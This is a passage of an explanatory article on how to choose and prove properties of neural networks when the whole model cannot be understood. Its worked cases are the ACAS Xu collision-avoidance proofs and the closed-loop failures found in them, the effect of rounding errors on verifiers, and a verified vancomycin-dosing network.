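# Choosing which properties of an AI model to verify when the whole model cannot be understood

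## What it means to verify one property of a model

Verifying a property of an AI model means establishing that a specific claim about the model is true. Engineers have long done this for bridges, aircraft software and medical devices, where they can usually read the design and say what each part is for. Large AI models are harder to verify because nobody directly designs their inner workings or can yet fully explain them. People who want firm assurance about such a model therefore choose a few claims and try to establish those. This may fail because a claim is false, or because the claims are all true but leave out something that matters.

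### What a trained network is

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to produce a new list for the next layer. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A training program sets the weights beforehand, starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

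Access to every weight in a model does little to explain what the model computes, even though the arithmetic is elementary. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates this with two tiny networks, each of which takes two numbers, passes them through three intermediate units and outputs one number. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a patient reader can work out that the network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of its two inputs. The second has the same shape but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −0.1. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes, and lists three outputs: 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These outputs suggest that it is a rough copy of the first network, but few people would guess that from its nine weights. Large language models have billions of weights, and researchers trying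 to explain them part by part have so far succeeded only for fragments.

### Why testing cannot finish the job

When a model's weights are unreadable, testing it on every possible input is not a practical alternative, because there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves far too many to test.

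Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe the difficulty in logical terms. One failure is enough to show that a program can fail, but showing that it never fails requires covering every input, and a list of passed tests does that only if the list is known to be complete. They concede that a real computer has a finite number of states, so someone could in principle check them all. But a memory of *n* bits has up to 2ⁿ states, which is too many to check when *n* is in the billions. The alternative is an argument that covers all inputs at once, and constructing one requires first stating exactly what it must prove.

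### Properties and specifications

A **property** is a claim about a model or system that is definite enough for someone to find it true or false. "This lift never moves while its doors are open" is a property. "This lift is safe" is too loose to be one, because two people could agree about everything the lift does and still disagree about whether it is safe. A **specification** is a property written in a formal language so that a tool can check or enforce it. The lift property could be written as "at every moment, if speed > 0 then doors = closed", which a program can compare with the control software.

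Specifications for neural networks mostly share one form, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write as a precondition *P* on the inputs and a postcondition *Q* on the outputs. For a network *f* the claim is

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

or in words, whenever an input satisfies *P*, the output satisfies *Q*. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies *P* and whose output breaks *Q*. If the tool can show that there is none, it has proved the property.

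A **behavioural property** concerns what a model outputs or does for given inputs. For example, pressing the button marked 3 brings a lift to the third floor. A **mechanistic property** concerns the computation inside, such as which parts produce an answer. In the lift, a switch on the door latch cuts the power to the motor. In Bollig's first network, one of the intermediate units holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second. The difference matters because many mechanisms can produce the behaviour observed so far. Two lifts may have identical safety records even though only one has the switch, if nobody has yet leaned on the other's door.

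Writing a good specification is often the hardest part of verification. Bollig gives the example of a network meant to recognise animals. To specify it fully, someone would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Researchers have tended to verify properties they can write down, most often local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a given input leave the network's answer unchanged. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) observe in *The CAISAR Platform* that research has concentrated on this property largely because it stays well defined even when fully specifying the network's task is impractical.

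Defining the property to verify is even harder for a chatbot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that the text does not contain. The requirement could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but verifying that would take a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. It could also use a measurable proxy for harm, but the proxy may track harm well in ordinary use and stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

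### Component or system, one run or several

In 2018 Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed the properties that researchers had tried to state about networks and sorted them in ways that are still useful. One of their distinctions is between a component and the system around it. Their example is automatic emergency braking. A camera feeds images to a network, the network labels the objects it detects, and a controller uses the labels to decide when to brake. A property of the component would be about the labels, and it runs straight into the trouble of defining a car in pixels. A property of the system is easy to state: while the vehicle is moving, its distance from any obstacle stays above some minimum Δ. In the notation that they use,

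$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{moving} \Rightarrow \text{distance} > \Delta],$$

where **G** means "at all times". No pixels appear in it.

An error by the network does not always endanger the system. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021), a talk on the same braking example, showed two images that the network had misclassified. One error was of no concern and the other was a real hazard, but someone who only counted the network's mistakes would score them the same. The survey describes deriving a requirement on the network from the system's requirement as an unsolved problem. Seshia and colleagues could use the braking requirement to work out where to search for dangerous inputs, but that did not give them a specification for the network.

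Their other distinction is how many runs a person must look at to catch a violation. For a *trace property*, one run is enough. The braking distance is an example, because a single drive on which the car gets too close is a violation. A *hyperproperty* is a claim about several runs compared with one another. Suppose a network decides loan applications, and the lender wants it never to refuse an applicant while accepting another who earns less and is otherwise identical. An auditor can't find a violation by checking each decision separately, however many there are, because a violation consists of two decisions. Most definitions of fairness are hyperproperties, and some of them concern rates across a whole population. Robustness around one fixed input is a trace property, while robustness for all inputs is a hyperproperty.

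### Three grades of assurance

The firmest way to establish a property is **formal verification**, a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. Bollig's second network is small enough to show how this works. The claim to prove is that whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output is within 1 of the larger input. Each ReLU either passes its number through or returns zero. For inputs in this range, that leaves three regions, and in each one the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The gap between the output and the larger input is then linear too, so its extreme values lie at the corners of the regions. Checking the corners takes only a few sums and shows that the output is never more than 0.853 too high (at the inputs 10 and 0) and never more than 0.006 too low (at 10 and 10), which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in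 the range.

Verification tools do this on a larger scale. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says they can solve the problem exactly if the network and the conditions are made of linear pieces, as here, but often compute looser bounds to save time. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the size of the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable models.

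A **statistical bound** is a weaker guarantee. An evaluator tests the model on randomly drawn inputs, counts the failures and infers an upper limit on the failure rate. If a thousand random prompts produce no failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for prompts drawn in the same way. The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes such guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, but also as liable to miss rare events and dependent on an assumption about which inputs will occur. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs.

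The third grade is a **reasoned argument** that combines test results, facts about how the developer trained the model, limits on what the model can access once deployed, and expert judgement. No formula measures the strength of such an argument, so a reader has to consider how each step might fail. Only this grade can cover a broad claim about a large model as it stands, which is why so much of the assurance that developers offer takes this form.

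Dalrymple and colleagues use a finer scale to rank ways of checking a model. It runs from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a guarantee whose proof is short enough for people to read and check. They put ad hoc tests at level 1 and automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, at level 4. They count only levels 8 and above as strong.

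### A true property and the right property

The proof about the small network rules out any counterexample between 0 and 10. Suppose a bank uses the network to show customers the higher of their two account balances, in thousands of pounds. A customer has overdrawn one account by £3,000 and the other by £2,000, so the inputs are −3 and −2. All three intermediate units are negative, so the ReLUs set them to zero and the network outputs only the constant that the last layer adds, 0.07. The customer sees a balance of £70 instead of −£2,000.

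The mistake was in the choice of property, because whoever chose the range 0 to 10 had not thought of overdrafts. If they had checked negative balances, a verification tool would have found the counterexample at once. Without that check, better tools or a more careful proof would not have helped.

Whether a model has a property and whether that property was the right one to check are separate questions. People often confuse them, for instance when they hear "formally verified" as "safe". Kang and Kim list four things that a proof of safety assumes but does not establish. The program that checks the proof must be sound, the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, the formal definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model in the proof must match the system that is actually running. Mathematicians and programmers have examined the first two at length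 because a great many proofs depend on them. The other two have to be checked again for each new application, and no derivation settles them. For example, one can prove that a program meets a formal definition of "no escape" and still have defined escape badly.

A proof can fail to match the running system for mundane reasons. Alberti and colleagues point out that most tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, although the network computes with rounded numbers. They also point out that deployed systems commonly rescale inputs before passing them to the network, a step the specification may leave out.

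A **coverage argument** answers the second question, as far as anything does. It explains why the chosen properties together address what matters for safety, drawing on knowledge of how people will use the system and what could hurt them. Checking the properties themselves cannot replace this argument.

### Where properties come from

Properties to verify in an AI model come mainly from four sources. In formal requirements, a system's engineers state what a component must do, and they or others translate those statements into specifications. In a hazard analysis, people start from the harms they want to prevent and work back to the system states that could lead to them. In a claim tree, people split a broad claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release", into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Red-team findings are failures that people or programs have provoked by attacking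 a model, and each can become a property to check in the next version.

The same questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow:

- Where did the properties come from?
- How firmly did anyone establish them?
- What argument says that they cover what matters for safety?
- What did they miss?

The last question is the hardest for the people doing the verification to answer, because a property they never thought to check can't produce a failed check. The bank's records would have shown only that one property had been proved. It usually takes an accident, an outside reviewer or a deliberately planted fault to reveal an omission.

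## Ten proved properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The standard example of proving chosen properties of a neural network involves ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because a table that size was a concern on certified aircraft hardware, they trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of an early prototype of these networks. Six held on every network they tested, and the other four had mixed results.

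### The networks and the properties

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model.

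Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. In full, it is

$$\rho \ge 55947.691\ \wedge\ v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145\ \wedge\ v_{\text{int}} \le 60\ \Rightarrow\ \text{score}_{\text{clear}} \le 1500,$$

where ρ is the distance in feet and the speeds are in feet per second. The intruder is more than ten miles away and flying at about 40 miles per hour or less, while the system's own aircraft is doing at least 780. The two angles can take any value. The property limits a score and leaves the advice open, because "clear of conflict" could score 1,400 and still lose to a turn that scored 1,300.

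| Property | Requirement in plain words | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly: advise a turn | 42 | Proved |
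| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

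The counterexample to property 8 revealed an error in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other violation, of property 2, led Katz and colleagues to change their minds about the property instead. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this acceptable. A counterexample proves that a network violates a property, but someone who understands aircraft has to decide whether to change the network or the property.

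### How a verifier decides

Katz and colleagues explain their tool, Reluplex, with a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input, *x*, and two ReLU units. One unit receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the output *y* is the sum of the two results. Suppose the claim is that *y* is at most 1 whenever *x* lies between −1 and 1. A verifier could settle it like this:

1. It writes down the input region, −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1.
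2. It adds the opposite of the desired output condition, *y* > 1. Any *x* that satisfies both is a counterexample.
3. It adds the network itself. The sums are linear equations, which standard algorithms handle well. The ReLUs are not linear, but each one is either on, passing its number through, or off, returning zero.
4. It splits the problem into cases. With the first unit on and the second off, *y* equals *x*, so *y* > 1 would need *x* > 1, which is outside the region. With the first off and the second on, *y* equals −*x*, and *x* would have to be below −1. If both are on or both are off, *x* and *y* are zero.
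5. Every case ends in a contradiction, so no counterexample exists and the verifier has proved the claim. If the claim had been that *y* is at most 0.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as *x* = 0.8.

With 300 ReLU units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by putting off the splits. It starts with values that may break some of the rules and fixes the violations one at a time. To check whether the small network can output at least 0.5 for an input between 0 and 1, it sets every value to zero and then raises the output to 0.5. The first unit must then output 0.5, so its input must also be 0.5, and so *x* must be 0.5. These values satisfy all the rules, so the network can output 0.5, and Reluplex has shown this without splitting. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

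It also tracks the range of values each number could take. If a unit's input can only be positive in the region under study, the unit is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled the rest. Even so, proving property 1 on 41 networks took 1.5 million splits and more than four and a half days of computing.

Some of this cost is probably unavoidable, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every network. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are each 1 for true or 0 for false, then

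$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, and a single ReLU can compute it. By joining many such pieces, one can build a network that reaches a certain output only if a large puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore be a fast solver for all such puzzles. Networks that people train for practical work are often much easier than this worst case.

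Checking a network for backdoors is harder still. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone has planted in the network through its training data. To find one, a tool must search for a single trigger that works across many inputs. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that this search is a level above certifying robustness in the usual ranking of hard problems, at least when the trigger is built from a fixed set of values. Unless that ranking collapses, which few theorists expect, no manageable number of robustness checks can replace the search.

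### What the tools can handle now

Most leading tools now rely on bounds that are quick to compute, and split the problem only when those bounds are too loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show how looseness arises. Suppose a network computes the sum and difference of two inputs between −1 and 1, then adds the results. The total is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. A tool that stores only a range for each number calculates that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2. It can therefore establish only that the total lies between −4 and 4, and cannot prove that the total stays below 3. A tool that expresses each number in terms of the original inputs gets the exact range, but needs more memory.

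Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 entries. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors. The runner-up was a tool that its makers built in two months with an AI coding agent. ACAS Xu is still a benchmark, with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds for each, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days.

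The largest network in the 2026 set is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some queries about it allow only a single pixel to change. Including a network in the set does not mean that any tool can answer every query about it. The set also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. To make them manageable, the proposers cut them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. One benchmark concerns text, but the network to verify is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model produces the numerical summaries of sentences that the classifier receives, and the proof does not cover that language model.

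Memory is one of the main limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one very wide layer can fill 4 gigabytes before verification starts. They split the weights between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds, and completed a proof about an image classifier with a few million parameters. Their method does not split the tool's own working numbers, which took up a larger share of memory the harder the tool had to search. Complete proofs are therefore practical for some networks hundreds of times larger than those of ACAS Xu, but large language models are about a thousand to a few hundred thousand times larger than those.

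### How much the ten properties cover

Cordeiro and colleagues, who count nine properties, report that the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated them. Julian and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, had also worked on replacing the lookup table with a network. The properties therefore came from people who knew the system well. They wanted to rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advice within regions where it should be uniform, and strong turns when the aircraft would not be at the same height for some time. They did not start from a collision and work back to what each network must do to prevent it. *Reluplex* offers no argument that the ten properties together ensure collision avoidance, and suggests proving this as future work.

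In total, the properties that Katz and colleagues proved cover at most 0.07% of any single network's inputs. The whole operating range includes distances up to 60,760 feet, speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder, and all angles. Property 1 covers only the top 7.9% of the distances, the top 5% of the aircraft's own speeds and the bottom 5% of the intruder's, which multiply to 0.02% of the inputs. Property 6 covers 0.05%, and property 3 about one input in 40 million. Property 7 would have covered all the inputs of one network, but its check was the one that timed out.

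Volume is a crude measure, because real encounters are not spread evenly and a small region could contain most of the danger. But property 3 is a poor example of such a region. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 20 feet sideways, so if the two are at the same height, the advice comes too late to matter.

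The plain-language descriptions also make some properties sound broader than they are. According to the description of property 6, the network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formal version also requires the intruder's heading to be within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite to the aircraft's own, so the proof does not cover distant intruders on other headings.

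### Robustness near known inputs and everywhere

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. They let each number in the input change by up to a chosen amount δ and asked whether this could change the network's advice. At the first input, Reluplex found a change of advice within δ = 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025. At three others, the advice stayed the same even at δ = 0.1, the largest value they tried.

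Local robustness properties are convenient because writing them requires no knowledge of aircraft, and a tool can generate one for each known input. But Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that small regions around known inputs cover the input space only sparsely, and a network in use is very likely to receive inputs outside them. They argue for global specifications, which apply to every possible input.

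A global definition of robustness cannot require any two inputs within δ of each other to get the same answer. Steps smaller than δ connect any input to any other, so the network would have to give every input the same answer. Workable definitions either allow the scores to change by a small amount ε or let the network mark some inputs as borderline. A verifier then has to compare two runs, and can do so by placing two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

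The tools have since improved in this respect. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version of the competition's specification language that can refer to several copies of a network, and the 2026 benchmarks include a set of monotonicity queries about the ACAS Xu networks. However, covering every input does not make a property sufficient. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be robust everywhere but useless for avoiding collisions.

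### Collisions that the proofs allowed

All ten properties concern a single run of a network, but a flight involves many runs. A network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and a second later the same network or another of the 45 receives new inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the loop avoids collisions.

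They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They called a state unsafe if the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. From each unsafe state they worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier states and advisories could have led there. If a chain of these states reached back to a moment when the intruder was still out of range, they had found a route to a near collision. To keep the search finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks, then replayed any near collision on the original networks without rounding.

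The search usually found a real near collision in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder came into range and the system commanded a turn immediately, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. This case doesn't show that the network gave bad advice, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the range at which the system reacts. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π. Those two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale.

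None of this contradicts the 2017 proofs, because networks could have every property that Katz and colleagues proved and still steer one aircraft into another.

Random testing would have been a weak substitute for the backward search. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, all with a very fast intruder, but most batches contained none when the aircraft were on converging heights. The backward search found near collisions at speeds where 150 million simulations of each kind had found none.

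They eventually proved a narrower claim, that the rounded version of the system is safe under the same ideal assumptions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster. At 964 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system. These networks were an early prototype, so the result is no evidence about the collision-avoidance equipment that aircraft carry today. It does show that people spent years improving their verification tools on ten properties before anyone checked, across the system's full operating range, the property it was built to satisfy.

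### Proofs about exact numbers, programs with rounded ones

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the difference between a verifier's exact arithmetic and a computer's rounded arithmetic can invalidate a proof. They searched for inputs on which rounding made a trained network violate the robustness that a verifier had declared. They also built networks that caused another kind of verifier to give wrong results. Their examples started from synthetic inputs, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images, within the distance that the verifier had certified.

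*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that anyone can check. The function *x* / (1 + |*x*|) always rises with *x* in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 when *x* is a few millionths above 15. One remedy would be to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

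Reluplex had the same problem. It used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the error small, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a sound result. VNN-COMP tightened its rules in 2026. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the property exactly, with no margin for rounding. Ladner and colleagues concede that a borderline case may still give a different result on another machine. In ACAS Xu, these errors look like a smaller concern than the closed loop, since the near collisions Bak and Tran found did not depend on tiny rounding differences.

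### "Have I written enough properties?"

Chip designers faced the coverage problem long before anyone verified a neural network. They could prove every property they had written for a circuit and still have no way to tell whether they had written enough. Katz, Grumberg and Geist (this is a different Katz) asked this in the title of a 1999 paper, *Have I Written Enough Properties?* Their method builds a model of everything the properties allow and compares it with the design. If the properties allow behaviour that the design never shows, they are too loose, and an error that produced that behaviour could pass every check.

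In a related method, an engineer tries to damage the design with a small change, called a mutation, and runs the proofs again. If a proof now fails, the properties constrain that part of the design. If all the proofs still pass, either the change was harmless or no property covers that part.

The network from Bollig that computes the larger of two numbers is small enough to try this on. Its three units compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂) and ReLU(−*x*₂), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. Suppose the only property is that the output is the larger input whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10. Now delete one unit at a time:

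- Without ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), the inputs 5 and 3 give 3 instead of 5, so the property fails.
- Without ReLU(*x*₂), the same inputs give 2, so it fails again.
- Without ReLU(−*x*₂), nothing changes, because that unit is always zero when *x*₂ is between 0 and 10. The property still holds.

The engineer can use the last result to find inputs that the property should also cover. A third of the network's units have no effect on whether the property holds, and they affect the output only when the second input is negative. For the inputs −3 and −2, the damaged network outputs 0 instead of −2. Extending the property to negative numbers would expose the damage and also have caught the bank's mistake with overdrafts.

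The ACAS Xu properties would do badly on a test like this. If someone replaced a network with one that gave the same scores in the regions covered by Katz and colleagues' proofs but advised a random turn everywhere else, every proved property would still hold. Auditors of language models similarly plant faults to see whether a test finds them.

Mutation has limits as a guide to coverage. Large networks contain a lot of redundancy, so many changes to their weights will be harmless, and an engineer would have to sort these from the changes that reveal a gap. Mutation also tests only whether the properties constrain the existing design. The slow aircraft could not get out of the way because the system started reacting too late, and no change to a network's weights would have revealed that.

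Ordinary software provides some evidence of where such gaps occur. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that run across several computers and that their developers had proved correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols central to the proofs. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers then built a testing tool aimed mainly at the boundaries between verified and unverified parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

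## A drug-dosing network: working back from the harm to a provable property

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) started with the harm they wanted to prevent, an overdose of the antibiotic vancomycin, and worked back to a condition on a neural network's output. They then proved that, in a simplified mathematical model of a patient, a network that meets this condition cannot cause an overdose, however many doses it gives. The engineers who wrote the ten collision-avoidance properties, by contrast, did not derive them from the collision they wanted to prevent.

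Doctors prescribe vancomycin for severe infections. Too much of it in the blood can damage the kidneys, and too little can leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues cite a hospital study in which 31.7% of patients on the drug developed kidney damage. Their network chooses a dose every 12 hours from five inputs: the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network is small, with two intermediate layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units.

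### From an overdose to a limit on one dose

The main safety property is that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a toxic limit, C_safe. A network verifier cannot check this directly, because the concentration depends on every earlier dose and on how the body handles the drug. Some tools analyze a network and its surroundings together, but their approximation errors grow with each step, so they cannot verify the property over unlimited time.

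Sirman and colleagues therefore needed a model of the body. They chose a standard one that treats it as a single container. A time *t* after a dose *D*, that dose contributes a concentration of

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right),$$

where *V* is the volume the drug spreads through, *k*ₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs it and *k*ₑ is the rate at which the body removes it. The contribution rises to a peak and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all the doses so far.

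They then asked what property of an opaque function would imply the main one. Call the function *f*: it takes the current concentration *c* and returns a dose. If none of the drug already in the blood went away, the new dose could safely add at most C_safe − *c*. So it is enough that, at every later time *t*,

$$c + C(f(c),t) \le C_{\text{safe}}.$$

A dose's contribution is highest at *t* = ln(*k*ₐ/*k*ₑ)/(*k*ₐ − *k*ₑ), so the inequality only needs to hold then. At that moment everything in the formula except *c* and *f*(*c*) is a constant for the patient. Collecting the constants into one number, κ, leaves

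$$c+\kappa f(c)\le C_{\text{safe}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{V}\left(\frac{k_a}{k_e}\right)^{-k_e/(k_a-k_e)}.$$

This is linear in the network's input and output, which is the form that verifiers handle well.

Made-up but plausible figures show what it requires. Let *k*ₐ be 1 per hour, *k*ₑ 0.1 per hour, *V* 50 litres and the limit 20 milligrams per litre. Each dose then peaks after about 2.6 hours, and κ is about 0.0155, so 1,000 milligrams adds 15.5 milligrams per litre at the peak. If a patient already has 8 milligrams per litre, the concentration can rise by 12 before it reaches the limit, so the network may give at most about 775 milligrams. The concentration would reach only 18.3, because the body eliminates some of the original 8 in the meantime. Twelve hours after the dose it is down to 7.6, and the network chooses the next dose.

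The condition covers any number of doses by induction. The argument requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak. Every earlier dose has therefore peaked by the time of the next one, and the drug already in the blood can only decline. If the new dose fits into the remaining room, the total stays under the limit until the following dose, when the same reasoning applies. Sirman and colleagues wrote this argument in Rocq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

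### Checking the network

The condition depends on only one of the five inputs, the concentration. A fever may be a reason to give more of the drug, but it does not change how far the concentration is below the limit. The Rocq proof can therefore treat the network as a function of concentration alone. The check on the network still has to include the other inputs, because a high temperature could raise the network's output above the permitted dose.

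Sirman and colleagues wrote the condition in Vehicle, a language for specifying network properties. Vehicle turns one specification into both a statement that Rocq can use and queries for Marabou, a solver descended from Reluplex. Marabou searches for a counterexample among all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with temperatures of 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre and concentrations from zero to the limit.

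The condition the researchers checked differs slightly from the one they derived. A counterexample to "at most C_safe" is a value strictly above C_safe, and Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so they required the total to be strictly below the limit instead. No dose can meet that requirement for a patient who is already at the limit, so they applied it only up to 99% of the limit. In the last 1%, the network's output must be below a tiny value ε. The proof treats any such output as no dose, so a real dispenser would have to withhold those doses too.

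Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, without a proof that Rocq can check. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver or in the translation could invalidate the result.

### What the proof assumes about the patient

The coverage argument here is a machine-checked proof that one condition on the network is enough to prevent overdoses in the modelled patient. With the ten aircraft properties, someone would have to judge whether they are enough. Sirman and colleagues say their closest predecessor is a 2024 method by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, who derived a condition for collision-avoidance networks from a proof about how the aircraft move. How well the dosing equations describe a real person remains an open question.

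Someone has to supply the patient's constants before the check, and the proof treats them as fixed for the whole treatment. But the kidneys remove vancomycin, so kidney damage, the harm the limit is meant to prevent, can lower *k*ₑ. Suppose an injury cuts *k*ₑ from 0.1 to 0.03 in the example above. The same 775-milligram dose then takes the concentration to about 21, over the limit. Measuring the concentration before every dose stops the error from growing without bound, but the calculation of the next safe dose is still wrong.

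Other assumptions are just as easy to break:

- Healthy adults often have white cell counts below 7,500 and temperatures below 36.5 °C, so a patient could leave the verified range by recovering.
- The total counts only doses that the controller gave, and leaves out any drug in the blood at the start. The induction should extend to that drug if the patient has fully absorbed it.
- The equations describe a swallowed dose. Doctors treating a bloodstream infection give vancomycin through a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.

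The condition's biggest omission is the harm from underdosing. A network that always output zero would satisfy the condition, and its patients could die of their infections. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they built it only to show that a network could meet the specification.

### Training a network to meet the condition

Last, they asked how to train such a network. They simulated 50 patients for 24 days and used a simple rule to choose the doses the network would learn to imitate. They recommend including examples near the limit and using property-driven training, although they didn't use property-driven training in the case study.

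Ordinary training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Property-driven training adds a penalty for breaking the specification. For the dosing network, the loss could be

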